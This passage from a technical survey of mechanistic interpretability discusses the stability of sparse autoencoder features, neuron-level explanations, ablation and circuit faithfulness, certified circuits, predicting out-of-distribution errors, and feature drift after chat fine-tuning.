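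Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature in one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the other 95. This is much higher than the Llama result, but the criterion for a match was looser and the SAEs were smaller, and Paulo and Belrose had already found that overlap falls as SAEs grow. About half of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About a tenth recurred in at most 5%, and these unstable features tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them did little harm to the model's predictions, even when four unstable features were removed for every stable one in the comparison. Training for longer reduced the unstable share, but only to about 8%.

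The features that vary most between runs seem to matter least individually, and they may also be different descriptions of the same thing. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 lying in a single plane. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every random seed. A learned feature from the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run, because each SAE divided the plane differently. In GPT-2, the unstable features of different SAEs also spanned closely matching spaces. This agreement is fairly weak, because the effective dimension of the space they span is about 60% of that of the full activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that the artificial data show how instability can arise, not that every unstable feature arises this way.

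Few developers will train 96 SAEs to find out which features to trust. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) predicts stability from six statistics of a single run. On Pythia-70M, the classifier ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 86.9% of the time, compared with 61% for a ranking by how often features are active. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours, and features with closer neighbours were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a crowded region should leave an SAE more freedom to divide it up, as in the plane. Stable features also tended to be active on the same words as their matches, with a typical correlation of 0.90, so the matches probably weren't just nearby directions that happened to pass the threshold. The classifier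 transferred well to larger Pythia models, but on GPT-2 small it did worse than chance until Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics for that model.

Neither good labels nor good reconstruction can replace these checks. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic labelling still gave many features high scores, but very few of the features recurred across seeds. According to *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), reconstruction can appear to have converged when the features of two SAEs match barely better than random directions would. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues want researchers to report agreement between runs as a standard measure, which would take little compute, at least for small SAEs. But recurrence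 is limited as evidence because, as Lim and colleagues point out, two features can be active on the same inputs without playing the same causal role. In both their study and the GPT-2 study, every seed also saw the training data in the same order, which probably makes features easier to match.

### Neurons instead of learned features

Researchers can avoid seed dependence by studying the model's own neurons instead of training a second network. A neuron here is a hidden unit inside one of the model's MLPs. When active, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. The model's weights determine these vectors, so two researchers who examine the same model find the same neurons. Most researchers gave up on neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

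Nick Cammarata disputed that view in an informal essay from October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from the image model InceptionV1, in which almost no last-layer neuron was easy to interpret. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. He calls this a working hypothesis. Earlier that year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that descriptions in terms of MLP neurons are as sparse as those in terms of SAE features, and traced circuits through the neurons directly.

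Shone and Dunlap (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, by examining both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of a Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output, since the tool is John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

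A separate question is whether neurons make for short explanations. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons they tested in one open model, and its prediction error rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many neurons per word or word-piece as the smallest.

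If these results hold up, treating neurons as the parts of a network removes the ambiguity about what the parts are, but it leaves open how to describe each neuron and how the neurons work together. For example, the automatic description of the "John" neuron, written from the inputs that activate it, does not mention John. Méloux and colleagues also found tens of thousands of interpretations of the XOR network, even though it had only six hidden neurons and all of them were visible.

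### Do we need a single explanation?

It may be a mistake to expect a single explanation. Williams and colleagues point out that mechanisms in the life sciences sit inside other mechanisms. The firing of a nerve cell is one simple step in an account of a reflex, but a whole mechanism to someone who studies ion channels. Scientists accept both accounts without asking which is the true one, a position philosophers call explanatory pluralism.

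One argument for accepting several explanations of the same network is that a useful description has to leave things out, and what it can safely leave out depends on the job. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions assume different underlying entities but make identical experimental predictions. Physicists use whichever makes the problem easier. By that standard, it is not a flaw that an SAE's features depend on its seed, and Paulo and Belrose recommend treating them as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space". There is also evidence that different tools suit different jobs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose individual neurons. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually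 detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

I think pluralism is right about all of this, and a network need not have one correct list of parts. But the worry about prediction remains. Physicists can safely exchange the two versions of mechanics because they can prove that the two agree, and nobody has such a proof for two circuits that passed tests on the same few thousand prompts. A difference of purpose can't account for the conflicting XOR explanations either, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately held the purpose and the type of simplification fixed so that the candidates would be rivals. Williams and colleagues want researchers to judge a decomposition partly by how well it supports prediction, so if two explanations predict different outputs for the same input, at least one of them fails by the pluralists' own standard.

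When several explanations fit the same network, researchers can look for experiments on which they disagree and run those, instead of trying to prove that one explanation is the only one. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make a compatible proposal in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They suggest treating the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis and looking for whatever stays the same when the seed or the level of description changes. If all the candidate explanations make the same prediction about a new input, a developer can use that prediction without choosing among them.

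This becomes less safe the more candidates the list leaves out. The two rules for the Mary and John task make different predictions for the sentences with the extra "Mary". GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" in most of those sentences, which favours the rival rule, but in the rest it preferred "John", which neither rule predicts.

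## Does an explanation found on some inputs hold on others?

The extra sentence about Mary was a problem for both rules because it was unlike the prompts they were based on. Researchers usually find an explanation on one collection of inputs and test it on more inputs of the same kind, so a good score may reflect the collection as well as the network. Researchers studying language models encountered this problem early, when they labeled single neurons.

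### One neuron, three collections of text

BERT, a language model from 2018, represents a sentence in its final layer as 768 numbers, or neurons. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried to label these neurons by reading the sentences that activated each one most. For neuron 221, these top sentences followed a different pattern in each dataset, although BERT's weights stayed the same. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the top ones were about the meaning of particular songs. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones reported events and began with a date. Among 198,085 sentences from novels, the top ones described somebody taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

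Other neurons behaved similarly. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top ten or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and in only 14% of the random sets, so they were not simply imagining the patterns. But neurons showed different patterns on different text, averaging 2.5 patterns each across four collections. Random directions gave patterns about as often as neurons did (82%), so a readable top ten is no evidence that a direction has a special role in the model.

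Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of this to geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region, and a simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its activations. The furthest sentences in one region may therefore not resemble the furthest along the same direction in another.

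Some directions kept their meaning across collections. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed one in all four collections, but that is far more than chance would produce.

The labels of SAE features have the same weakness, because they also come from the most active passages. Reading passages from several sources is an easy precaution, but it can make a neuron seem to have several functions when it has only one. The "John" neuron in Llama, for example, had one effect on the output despite its varied inputs. Bolukbasi and colleagues did not examine how neuron 221 affects BERT's output, so their result discredits the labels but does not show that the neuron has three separate functions.

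### Simplified networks on new inputs

Because a label for part of a network is hard to score, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, replaced part of a network with a simplified version and counted how often the modified network made the same prediction as the original. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The task was to predict the right closing bracket when its partner was at least ten positions back. The trained models were perfect on arrangements of opening and closing brackets seen in training, almost perfect on new arrangements, and about 75% accurate on sequences nested more deeply than in training.

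The simplification concerned the attention head in the second layer. A head decides how much to draw from an earlier position by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query $q$ from the current position and a key $k$ from the earlier one. Researchers often study only the few directions in which queries and keys vary most across a sample of training data. If the columns of $V_r$ are the top $r$ directions, then

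$$q^\top k = q^\top V_r V_r^\top k + q^\top (I - V_r V_r^\top) k,$$

and the simplified network drops the second term.

A network simplified to the four directions that accounted for the most variation in a training sample made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements its predictions diverged considerably, even though the original still got nearly all of them right. Anyone who had studied the simplified version would have underestimated the original. The four directions carried coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which was enough for the easier sequences. The discarded directions carried finer distinctions that the original relied on when the arrangement was new.

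Another simplification made the head attend only to the highest-scoring position, which requires no data sample. It matched the original network on new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so, unlike the previous simplification, it overestimated the network's performance there.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified heads agreed with the originals less often in the new languages, although deeper nesting within Java made no noticeable difference. The gap was widest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on those characters to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in an unseen language. That head seems to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies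 what came next. The models were small, and the researchers simplified one head at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger errors.

### The choice of ablation changes the circuit

Researchers who study circuits choose both the prompts and what to put in place of the components they switch off, or ablate. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six such choices, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, which values to substitute, and at which positions in the sentence to substitute them. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

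The circuit for the Mary and John task kept 87% of the model's logit difference in its original test. When Miller and colleagues varied the test method, the score rose above 100% or fell below zero. A score below zero means that the circuit gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Substituting activations from a single prompt with three unrelated names gave lower scores than substituting an average over many such prompts. Ablating connections instead of components gave much higher scores. The version closest to the discoverers' claim, with particular connections at particular positions, typically scored well over 100%, which means that the gap between the right and wrong names was larger in the circuit than in the full network.

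The prompts mattered too. Scores were higher when the repeated name was the first of the two. Even the order of the arithmetic made a difference. If $F$ is the circuit's logit difference on a prompt and $M$ is the full model's, a researcher can report either

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[F]}{\mathbb{E}[M]} \quad\text{or}\quad \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F}{M}\right].$$

If the model's differences on two invented prompts are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 3 and 2, the first formula gives 100% and the second 137.5%. The original study used the first, in which prompts where the circuit's difference is too small can offset prompts where it is too large. In GPT-2 small, scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

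Whether a connection appears to be part of a circuit can depend on the kind of ablation used to test it. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly because its weights come from a program. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Substituting activations from another input makes this connection appear unnecessary, because positions are the same in every input and the signal doesn't change, but setting it to zero destroys the signal and makes it appear essential. Three automatic methods had previously seemed to miss part of the correct circuit in this model, but all three recovered it perfectly once the correct circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation as the methods used.

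Similarly, a circuit found with averages or substitutions can leave out the mechanism for anything the prompts share, such as the decision to produce a name at all. If new inputs differ in one of those respects, the missing mechanism may become the important one.

### A guarantee against small changes to the examples

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) describe a four-step procedure that partly remedies the sensitivity to examples. The procedure works with any method of finding circuits, and they prove that its decisions withstand a limited number of changes to the examples.

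1. Delete each example from the collection with a fixed probability $p$.
2. Run the discovery method on the examples that remain, and record which components it puts in the circuit.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times with fresh random deletions.
4. Keep a component if it was in the circuit in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, reject it if it was absent in more than that share, and otherwise leave it undecided. The final circuit omits undecided components.

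The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose somebody adds, removes or replaces $r$ examples. With probability $p^r$, a run deletes all the affected examples anyway, and its result is the same as before. A component's share of the runs can therefore fall by at most $1 - p^r$. If it began above $\tau$, it is still in the majority as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r)$ is at least one half, which gives

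$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues used $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$. One changed image can lower a share of 0.95 by at most 0.40, to 0.55, which is still a majority. Two changed images could lower it to 0.31, which is not, so the guarantee covers one change in a collection of 50 images. For GPT-2 small, it covers between 8 and 59 changes in a collection of 100 prompts. Covering 59 changes requires deleting 99% of the prompts in each run, which leaves one prompt on average.

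The guarantee has a statistical confidence of 99.9% and can take little extra computing time. On an image classifier, finding a single circuit took about one second, and 1,000 separate runs took 1,007 seconds. Anani and colleagues cut this to 2.4 seconds by computing each image's scores once and reusing them, which works only if the discovery method scores examples separately. Protecting against more changes also requires more examples, because a high deletion rate leaves too few to work with. With 50 images, the circuits became noticeably worse when the guarantee was extended to 11 changes, but with 1,000 images they still did well at 59.

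Anani and colleagues prove that a certified component keeps its majority, which is slightly weaker than their claim that the certified circuit stays the same. In the image example, a component's share could drop from 0.95 to 0.55, which is below the threshold, so a second run of the procedure would leave it undecided and omit it. The proof also doesn't cover components that were undecided in the first run, and a change of examples could bring some of them into the circuit.

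A larger limitation is that a stable circuit can still be a poor explanation. The guarantee covers only which components a method selects, not whether those components do what the network does or what would happen with a different kind of ablation. On ImageNet-A, a set of images collected because classifiers get them wrong, the full network was 7% accurate and the certified circuits were 94% accurate. That may make the circuits useful as classifiers, but an explanation of the network should also reproduce its mistakes.

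The high score is partly due to the test design. Each class's circuit is tested only on images of that class, so a crocodile circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. The certified circuits scored 98% even on ImageNet-O, whose images show objects that belong to none of the classes.

The results on language tasks are less dramatic and easier to accept. The certified circuit for the Mary and John task had 58% fewer connections than the ordinary one and was just as accurate. On a harder version of the task with distracting clauses added, the certified circuit was right 91% of the time, the ordinary circuit 85% and the full model 79%. These are encouraging signs that unstable components are often unnecessary, but the results were measured rather than proven. The mathematical guarantee covers changes to only a few examples, whereas a real change in how people use a model could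 alter all of them.

### Predicting when a model will be wrong

A more demanding test is whether an explanation predicts behaviour on inputs that weren't used to find it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such prediction the main way to judge a theory's accuracy, and complain that AI research rarely attempts it. The strongest positive result comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They used mechanisms identified by earlier research to predict which answers Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, would get wrong after the prompts were changed. They chose changes that kept the task the same but made the model less accurate.

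| Task | Variable inside the model | Changes to the prompt (accuracy before and after) |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | which of the two names is the answer | Chinese names (98% to 83%); new wording (98% to 71%) |
| Is a price within a range? | whether it is above the lower limit; whether it is below the upper one | new currency symbol (96% to 91%); typing errors (96% to 80%) |
| Which country is a city in? | the country | labels in another language (90% to 86%); unhelpful worked examples (90% to 78%) |
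| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | the position of the chosen option | new option labels (65% to 60%); a distracting fifth option (65% to 55%) |
| Pretending not to know Harry Potter | whether to refuse | longer passages (97% to 96%); new wording (97% to 92%) |

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, assumes that a model which answers reliably does so by the known mechanism. If the mechanism is missing on a new prompt, the answer is probably wrong. To check for the mechanism, the researchers first locate the variable by running distributed alignment search on prompts the model answers correctly. They then copy the variable's activations from the new prompt into runs on several of those prompts, and see whether each output changes as expected under that mechanism.

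Suppose the new prompt is about Anna and Tom, Tom is the giver, and the model has answered "Anna". The variable should then hold the value "first". Copied into a trusted prompt that begins with John and Mary, it should make the model answer "John", whatever it answered before. With $k$ trusted prompts, the score for the new prompt is the share that come out as predicted:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{output}_i = \text{prediction}_i\big].$$

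This is an interchange intervention, but Huang and colleagues score each input separately to find out whether the explanation applies to it.

Value probing takes less compute because it needs no swaps once researchers have located the variable. A linear classifier learns from trusted prompts to predict the variable's value from the activations that represent it. For a new prompt, the score is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value. A low score suggests that the activations lie between two values or outside the range of both. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which can be rare and expensive to collect.

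Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its answer, and with probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones without any knowledge of the mechanism. Their measure was AUC-ROC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold for raising an alarm varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one:

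$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\big(f(x_{\text{right}}) > f(x_{\text{wrong}})\big),$$

with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. With Chinese names in the Mary and John task, it scored 0.997, while the best score from using the model's confidence was 0.767. Value probing was less dependable, scoring 0.870 on prices with typing errors, ahead of the ordinary probes, but only 0.611 on the Chinese names.

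In the city task, the advantage of counterfactual simulation over the model's confidence grew with the size of the change in inputs. The prompt gave two worked examples with cities from the same country and then asked about a city elsewhere. When the examples came from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and the AUC-ROC was 0.903 for confidence and 0.932 for counterfactual simulation. When they came from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC-ROC for confidence fell to 0.693, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.931.

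The advantage was smaller or absent where researchers knew only part of the mechanism. On ordinary exam questions, simulation scored 0.785, below confidence at 0.810. With the distracting fifth option, simulation led by only 0.810 to 0.770. The exam, MMLU, mixes subjects such as abstract algebra and international law that share little beyond the multiple-choice format. The known variable records which option the model will pick, but not how it reached that choice. A model that mixes up two legal doctrines may represent "third option" just as clearly as one that applies them correctly, so checking the variable can't reveal the error. Huang and colleagues found something similar in early layers, where some activations did very well in swap tests but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is correct.

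This is good evidence that an explanation can be useful beyond the inputs on which researchers found it, but it doesn't show that the model used the mechanism on every new input. The method succeeds because the mechanism tends to be present when the model is right and absent or garbled when it is wrong, so researchers can check whether the explanation applies to a given input. The most impressive results are also on tasks where a few lines of ordinary code would give the right answer, so the model's answers can be checked without examining its internals. The new prompts kept the old task and followed fixed templates. The method can work for open-ended requests only if researchers first find mechanisms for them.

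### Patterns that predict a rule without producing it

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) complicates this conclusion with an experiment on 270 small transformers trained to classify sequences of round brackets. Every training sequence either had properly nested brackets or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting. The researchers then tested the models on sequences such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are improperly nested. Some models accepted these sequences and others rejected them.

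Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule a model had learned by looking only at its attention on familiar sequences. At the end of a sequence, some attention heads separated the positions where closing brackets had so far outnumbered opening ones from the rest. Checking the nesting requires this information. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the improperly nested sequences. Of all the models that rejected more than half, 68% had such a head.

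The first figure is less remarkable than it looks, because very few two-layer models learned to count. But the relation held separately for two-layer and three-layer models, and it provided information that the training settings did not. In a second experiment, 79 models learned to turn English statements into questions. Of the models with a different attention pattern, on the main verb's auxiliary, 76% had learned the grammatical rule, and 85% of the models that had learned the rule had the pattern.

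The researchers then removed the attention patterns by forcing the heads to attend equally to all earlier positions. For some of the bracket heads, this made the models follow the nesting rule less well, as a causal explanation would suggest. For others, it made the models follow the rule better, so these heads had been interfering with the rule even though models that had them were more likely to follow it. In the question task, removing the pattern left behaviour on new sentences essentially unchanged.

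A pattern doesn't have to cause a behaviour to predict it on new inputs. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where red hair is associated with a different response to painkillers. They defend instrumentalism, the view that a scientific theory is successful if it predicts well, even if the things it refers to are not the real causes.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the researchers were predicting different things. Huang and colleagues predicted which answers of one model would be wrong. Li and colleagues predicted which rule each model in a large population had learned, and they could tell what the attention pattern indicated by comparing dozens of similar models. Nobody has 270 separately trained copies of a commercial language model to compare in this way. A correlation between attention pattern and learned rule may also disappear in a model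 trained with a different procedure. Such a correlation is also a poor basis for repairs, because an engineer who strengthened the interfering heads to reinforce the nesting rule would weaken the rule instead.

The results of causal tests also depend on the inputs. Removing the attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the new ones. Across models, the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suspect that backup components compensate for the loss on familiar inputs but become unreliable on other inputs. In an extreme case, 18 single-layer models classified familiar sequences almost perfectly but judged the new ones by their first bracket alone. That shortcut would have failed on many of the familiar sequences, so the models cannot have been relying on it there. An ablation on familiar inputs could easily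 have missed whatever part of the network produced it.

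## What does fine-tuning do to features and circuits already identified?

Fine-tuning can undermine an explanation even on familiar inputs, because it changes the weights. The usual case is a chat model. Developers start with a base model, trained only to continue ordinary text, and fine-tune it on conversations. They may already have an SAE, labelled features and a few circuits for the base model, and training a new SAE for every version is expensive.

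Suppose an SAE for the base model has a feature labelled "tax law". After fine-tuning, three things may still be true: the SAE reconstructs the activations accurately, the tax feature is active on passages about tax and inactive elsewhere, and adding or removing it changes the model's answers in the same way as before. Any of these can remain true without the others. If fine-tuning changes only the layers after the SAE's layer, the SAE receives the same activations as before for a given text. Reconstruction and feature activity then can't change, but the later layers may use the tax feature differently. If fine-tuning changes only the earlier layers, the later ones respond to a given activation as before, but the feature may become active on different passages.

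### Reusing the base model's dictionary

In 2024, researchers tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the middle layers of three base models also worked on the models' chat versions. They worked surprisingly well for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. On ordinary text, the base SAE explained 60.9% of the variation in the activations of Mistral's chat version, compared with 69.2% for an SAE trained on the chat version itself. Replacing the chat model's activations with either SAE's reconstructions made its predictions only slightly worse, and by nearly the same amount. These figures exclude a small share of activations (under 1%), mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks, that were so large that the base SAE failed on them. Briefly training the base SAE further on the chat model largely fixed this problem.

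The same approach failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose weights differ unusually much between the base and chat versions. This suggests that the approach succeeded on other models because light fine-tuning barely changes the activations, so a dictionary for one version also fits the other.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (*Feature Drift*, 2026) argue that this is only part of the explanation. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each, and measured the share of variation that the SAEs left unexplained. Switching from ordinary text to chat conversations increased this share by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model on the same conversations added another 2–3%. Most of the total increase of 7–8% therefore came from the change of text rather than the change of weights. The Qwen models showed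 almost no increase, perhaps because their base versions had already been trained on a lot of conversation. SAEs trained directly on the chat models still did better than the base-model SAEs, even with a quarter as much training data.

The deepest layers in that study were about three quarters of the way through each model. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, tested deeper layers of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in a text of blanks over many steps instead of writing from left to right. They inserted two SAEs into the instruction-tuned version, one trained on the base model and one on the instruction-tuned model. At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the two were almost interchangeable. At layer 27, the deepest they tested, the base SAE worsened the model's predictions much more, especially while the model was responding to instructions. They suspect that the base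 SAE lacks directions that the model starts using at that layer after instruction tuning. A successful transfer in a middle layer is therefore weak evidence about the last layers.

### Do old features become active at new times?

Galichin and colleagues also asked how a base dictionary can describe a chat model when the activations do differ. They ran both versions of each model on the same 10 million tokens of ordinary text and kept the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. That was about 13% of tokens in the early and late layers and 17% in the middle ones. For these tokens they calculated two ratios. The explained ratio is

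$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}\big(x_{\text{chat}},\, \mathrm{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}})\big)}{\mathrm{MSE}\big(x_{\text{chat}},\, x_{\text{base}}\big)},$$

where $x_{\text{base}}$ and $x_{\text{chat}}$ are the two models' activations and MSE is the mean squared difference. A value below 1 means that the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The results ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the SAE captured something about the chat model that was not simply left over from the base model. The intersection ratio is

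$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|},$$

where $F$ is the set of features active on a token. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. These SAEs keep 100 features active at a time, so the two models had between about 18 and 67 of their 100 features in common.

Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when and how strongly existing features activate, which they call feature drift. If so, a developer can keep the old feature dictionary, but some features may respond to different inputs than before.

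The data are consistent with drift but don't establish it. Galichin and colleagues chose these tokens because the activations differed, and different activations usually have different active features, whatever the cause. To judge an overlap of 0.1 to 0.5, we would need to know the overlap between two equally distant activations within one model, for example after a small change of wording. They report no such comparison. Their ratio also gives every active feature equal weight. Because the SAE keeps only the 100 strongest features, a slight change can replace the 100th with the 101st, and many such swaps would lower the ratio without much change in what the activation represents.

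Good reconstruction has other possible explanations too. With 65,536 directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions, an SAE can approximate many activations by combining features in ways that have little to do with their labels. A concept the chat model learned from scratch could therefore appear as an odd mixture of old features. The explained ratio is also a fairly easy test to pass on the chosen tokens. If two activations have equal length and a cosine of 0.9, their squared distance is $2(1 - 0.9) = 0.2$ times their squared length, so an SAE's squared error can be almost that large and the ratio will still be below 1.

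A case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B provides more direct support. Galichin and colleagues used the base dictionary to find the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests relative to harmless ones, first in the base model and then in the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. The features on the chat model's list were much more closely connected to its refusals than those on the base model's list, although they captured only part of the refusal signal. So refusal seems to use features that existed before fine-tuning. However, only the chat model received the requests with its usual conversation markers, so format may explain part of the difference between the lists.

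Some drift may be predictable. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems and used the same SAE to compare its features before and after. The 100 features that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change, and the model's accuracy in mathematics fell quickly when the researchers set the most changed features to zero. They could identify many of these features in advance by putting worked solutions in the original model's prompt. Of the 100 features that shifted most with this prompt, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most in fine-tuning. A score based on the predicted features correlated above 0.7 with how much the model's accuracy later changed in different subjects, which is useful for deciding what to retest after an update. But Zhang and colleagues assume, based on earlier work, that a feature usually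 stands for the same concept after fine-tuning, so their result can't be evidence for that assumption.

### Does a feature keep its effect?

After fine-tuning, a feature can remain active on the right inputs but lose its influence or its usefulness for predicting failure. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested for both changes in Gemma 2 2B. They gave the base model short Python problems, each with three tests, and found one SAE feature whose activity at the end of the prompt predicted failure and another that could turn some wrong solutions into right ones. They then used the same features on the instruction-tuned model.

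The detector's F1 score fell from 0.821 to 0.772. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of failures that set off an alarm:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Tahimic and Cheng take this as a sign that error detection remains reliable. But the base model solved only 29.9% of the problems, so a detector that flagged every answer as wrong would have had a precision of 0.701, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.824. The instruction-tuned model solved 38.4%, which lowers that detector's F1 to 0.762. The feature was therefore about as good as flagging every answer in both models, and its F1 probably fell mostly because there were fewer failures to detect. This makes F1 the wrong measure of whether fine-tuning damaged the feature. Its AUC-ROC in the base model was only about 0.6, not far above guessing, so it was a weak detector even before fine-tuning.

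Steering with the other feature at the same strength corrected 4.04% of the base model's wrong solutions and 2.93% of the instruction-tuned model's. Both effects were statistically significant, so the direction still had some effect after tuning. The decline is hard to interpret because the instruction-tuned model had already solved some of the problems that the base model got wrong, and the remaining ones may have been harder to fix. The effect was also weak even in the base model. Steering broke 14.66% of that model's correct solutions, and in a related test, removing an unrelated feature's direction from the model's weights fixed 5.5% of the wrong ones.

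### Concepts that only look new

A dictionary from the base model can describe the chat model only in terms of old features, so it cannot reveal a new one. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on both models at once. It gives each feature a single activity $f_j(x)$, which the two models share, but a separate direction in each:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

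A feature helps reconstruct only the chat model's activations if its direction has near-zero length in the base model but not in the chat model. Researchers had found many such chat-only features and suspected that fine-tuning had introduced them.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that many of these features are products of the training method. The original crosscoders kept features sparse with a penalty proportional to

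$$\sum_j f_j(x)\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big).$$

This penalty can erase a concept that is present in both models from the crosscoder's description of the model where it is weaker. In a simplified case, a concept has an activity of 1 and contributes an amount $c$ to a model's activations. Training sets the crosscoder's length $d$ for that model to the value that minimises $(c - d)^2 + \lambda d$, which is $c - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a concept that contributes 2 in the chat model gets a length of 1.8 there. If it contributes 0.1 in the base model, it gets a length of zero there and appears to exist only in the chat model.

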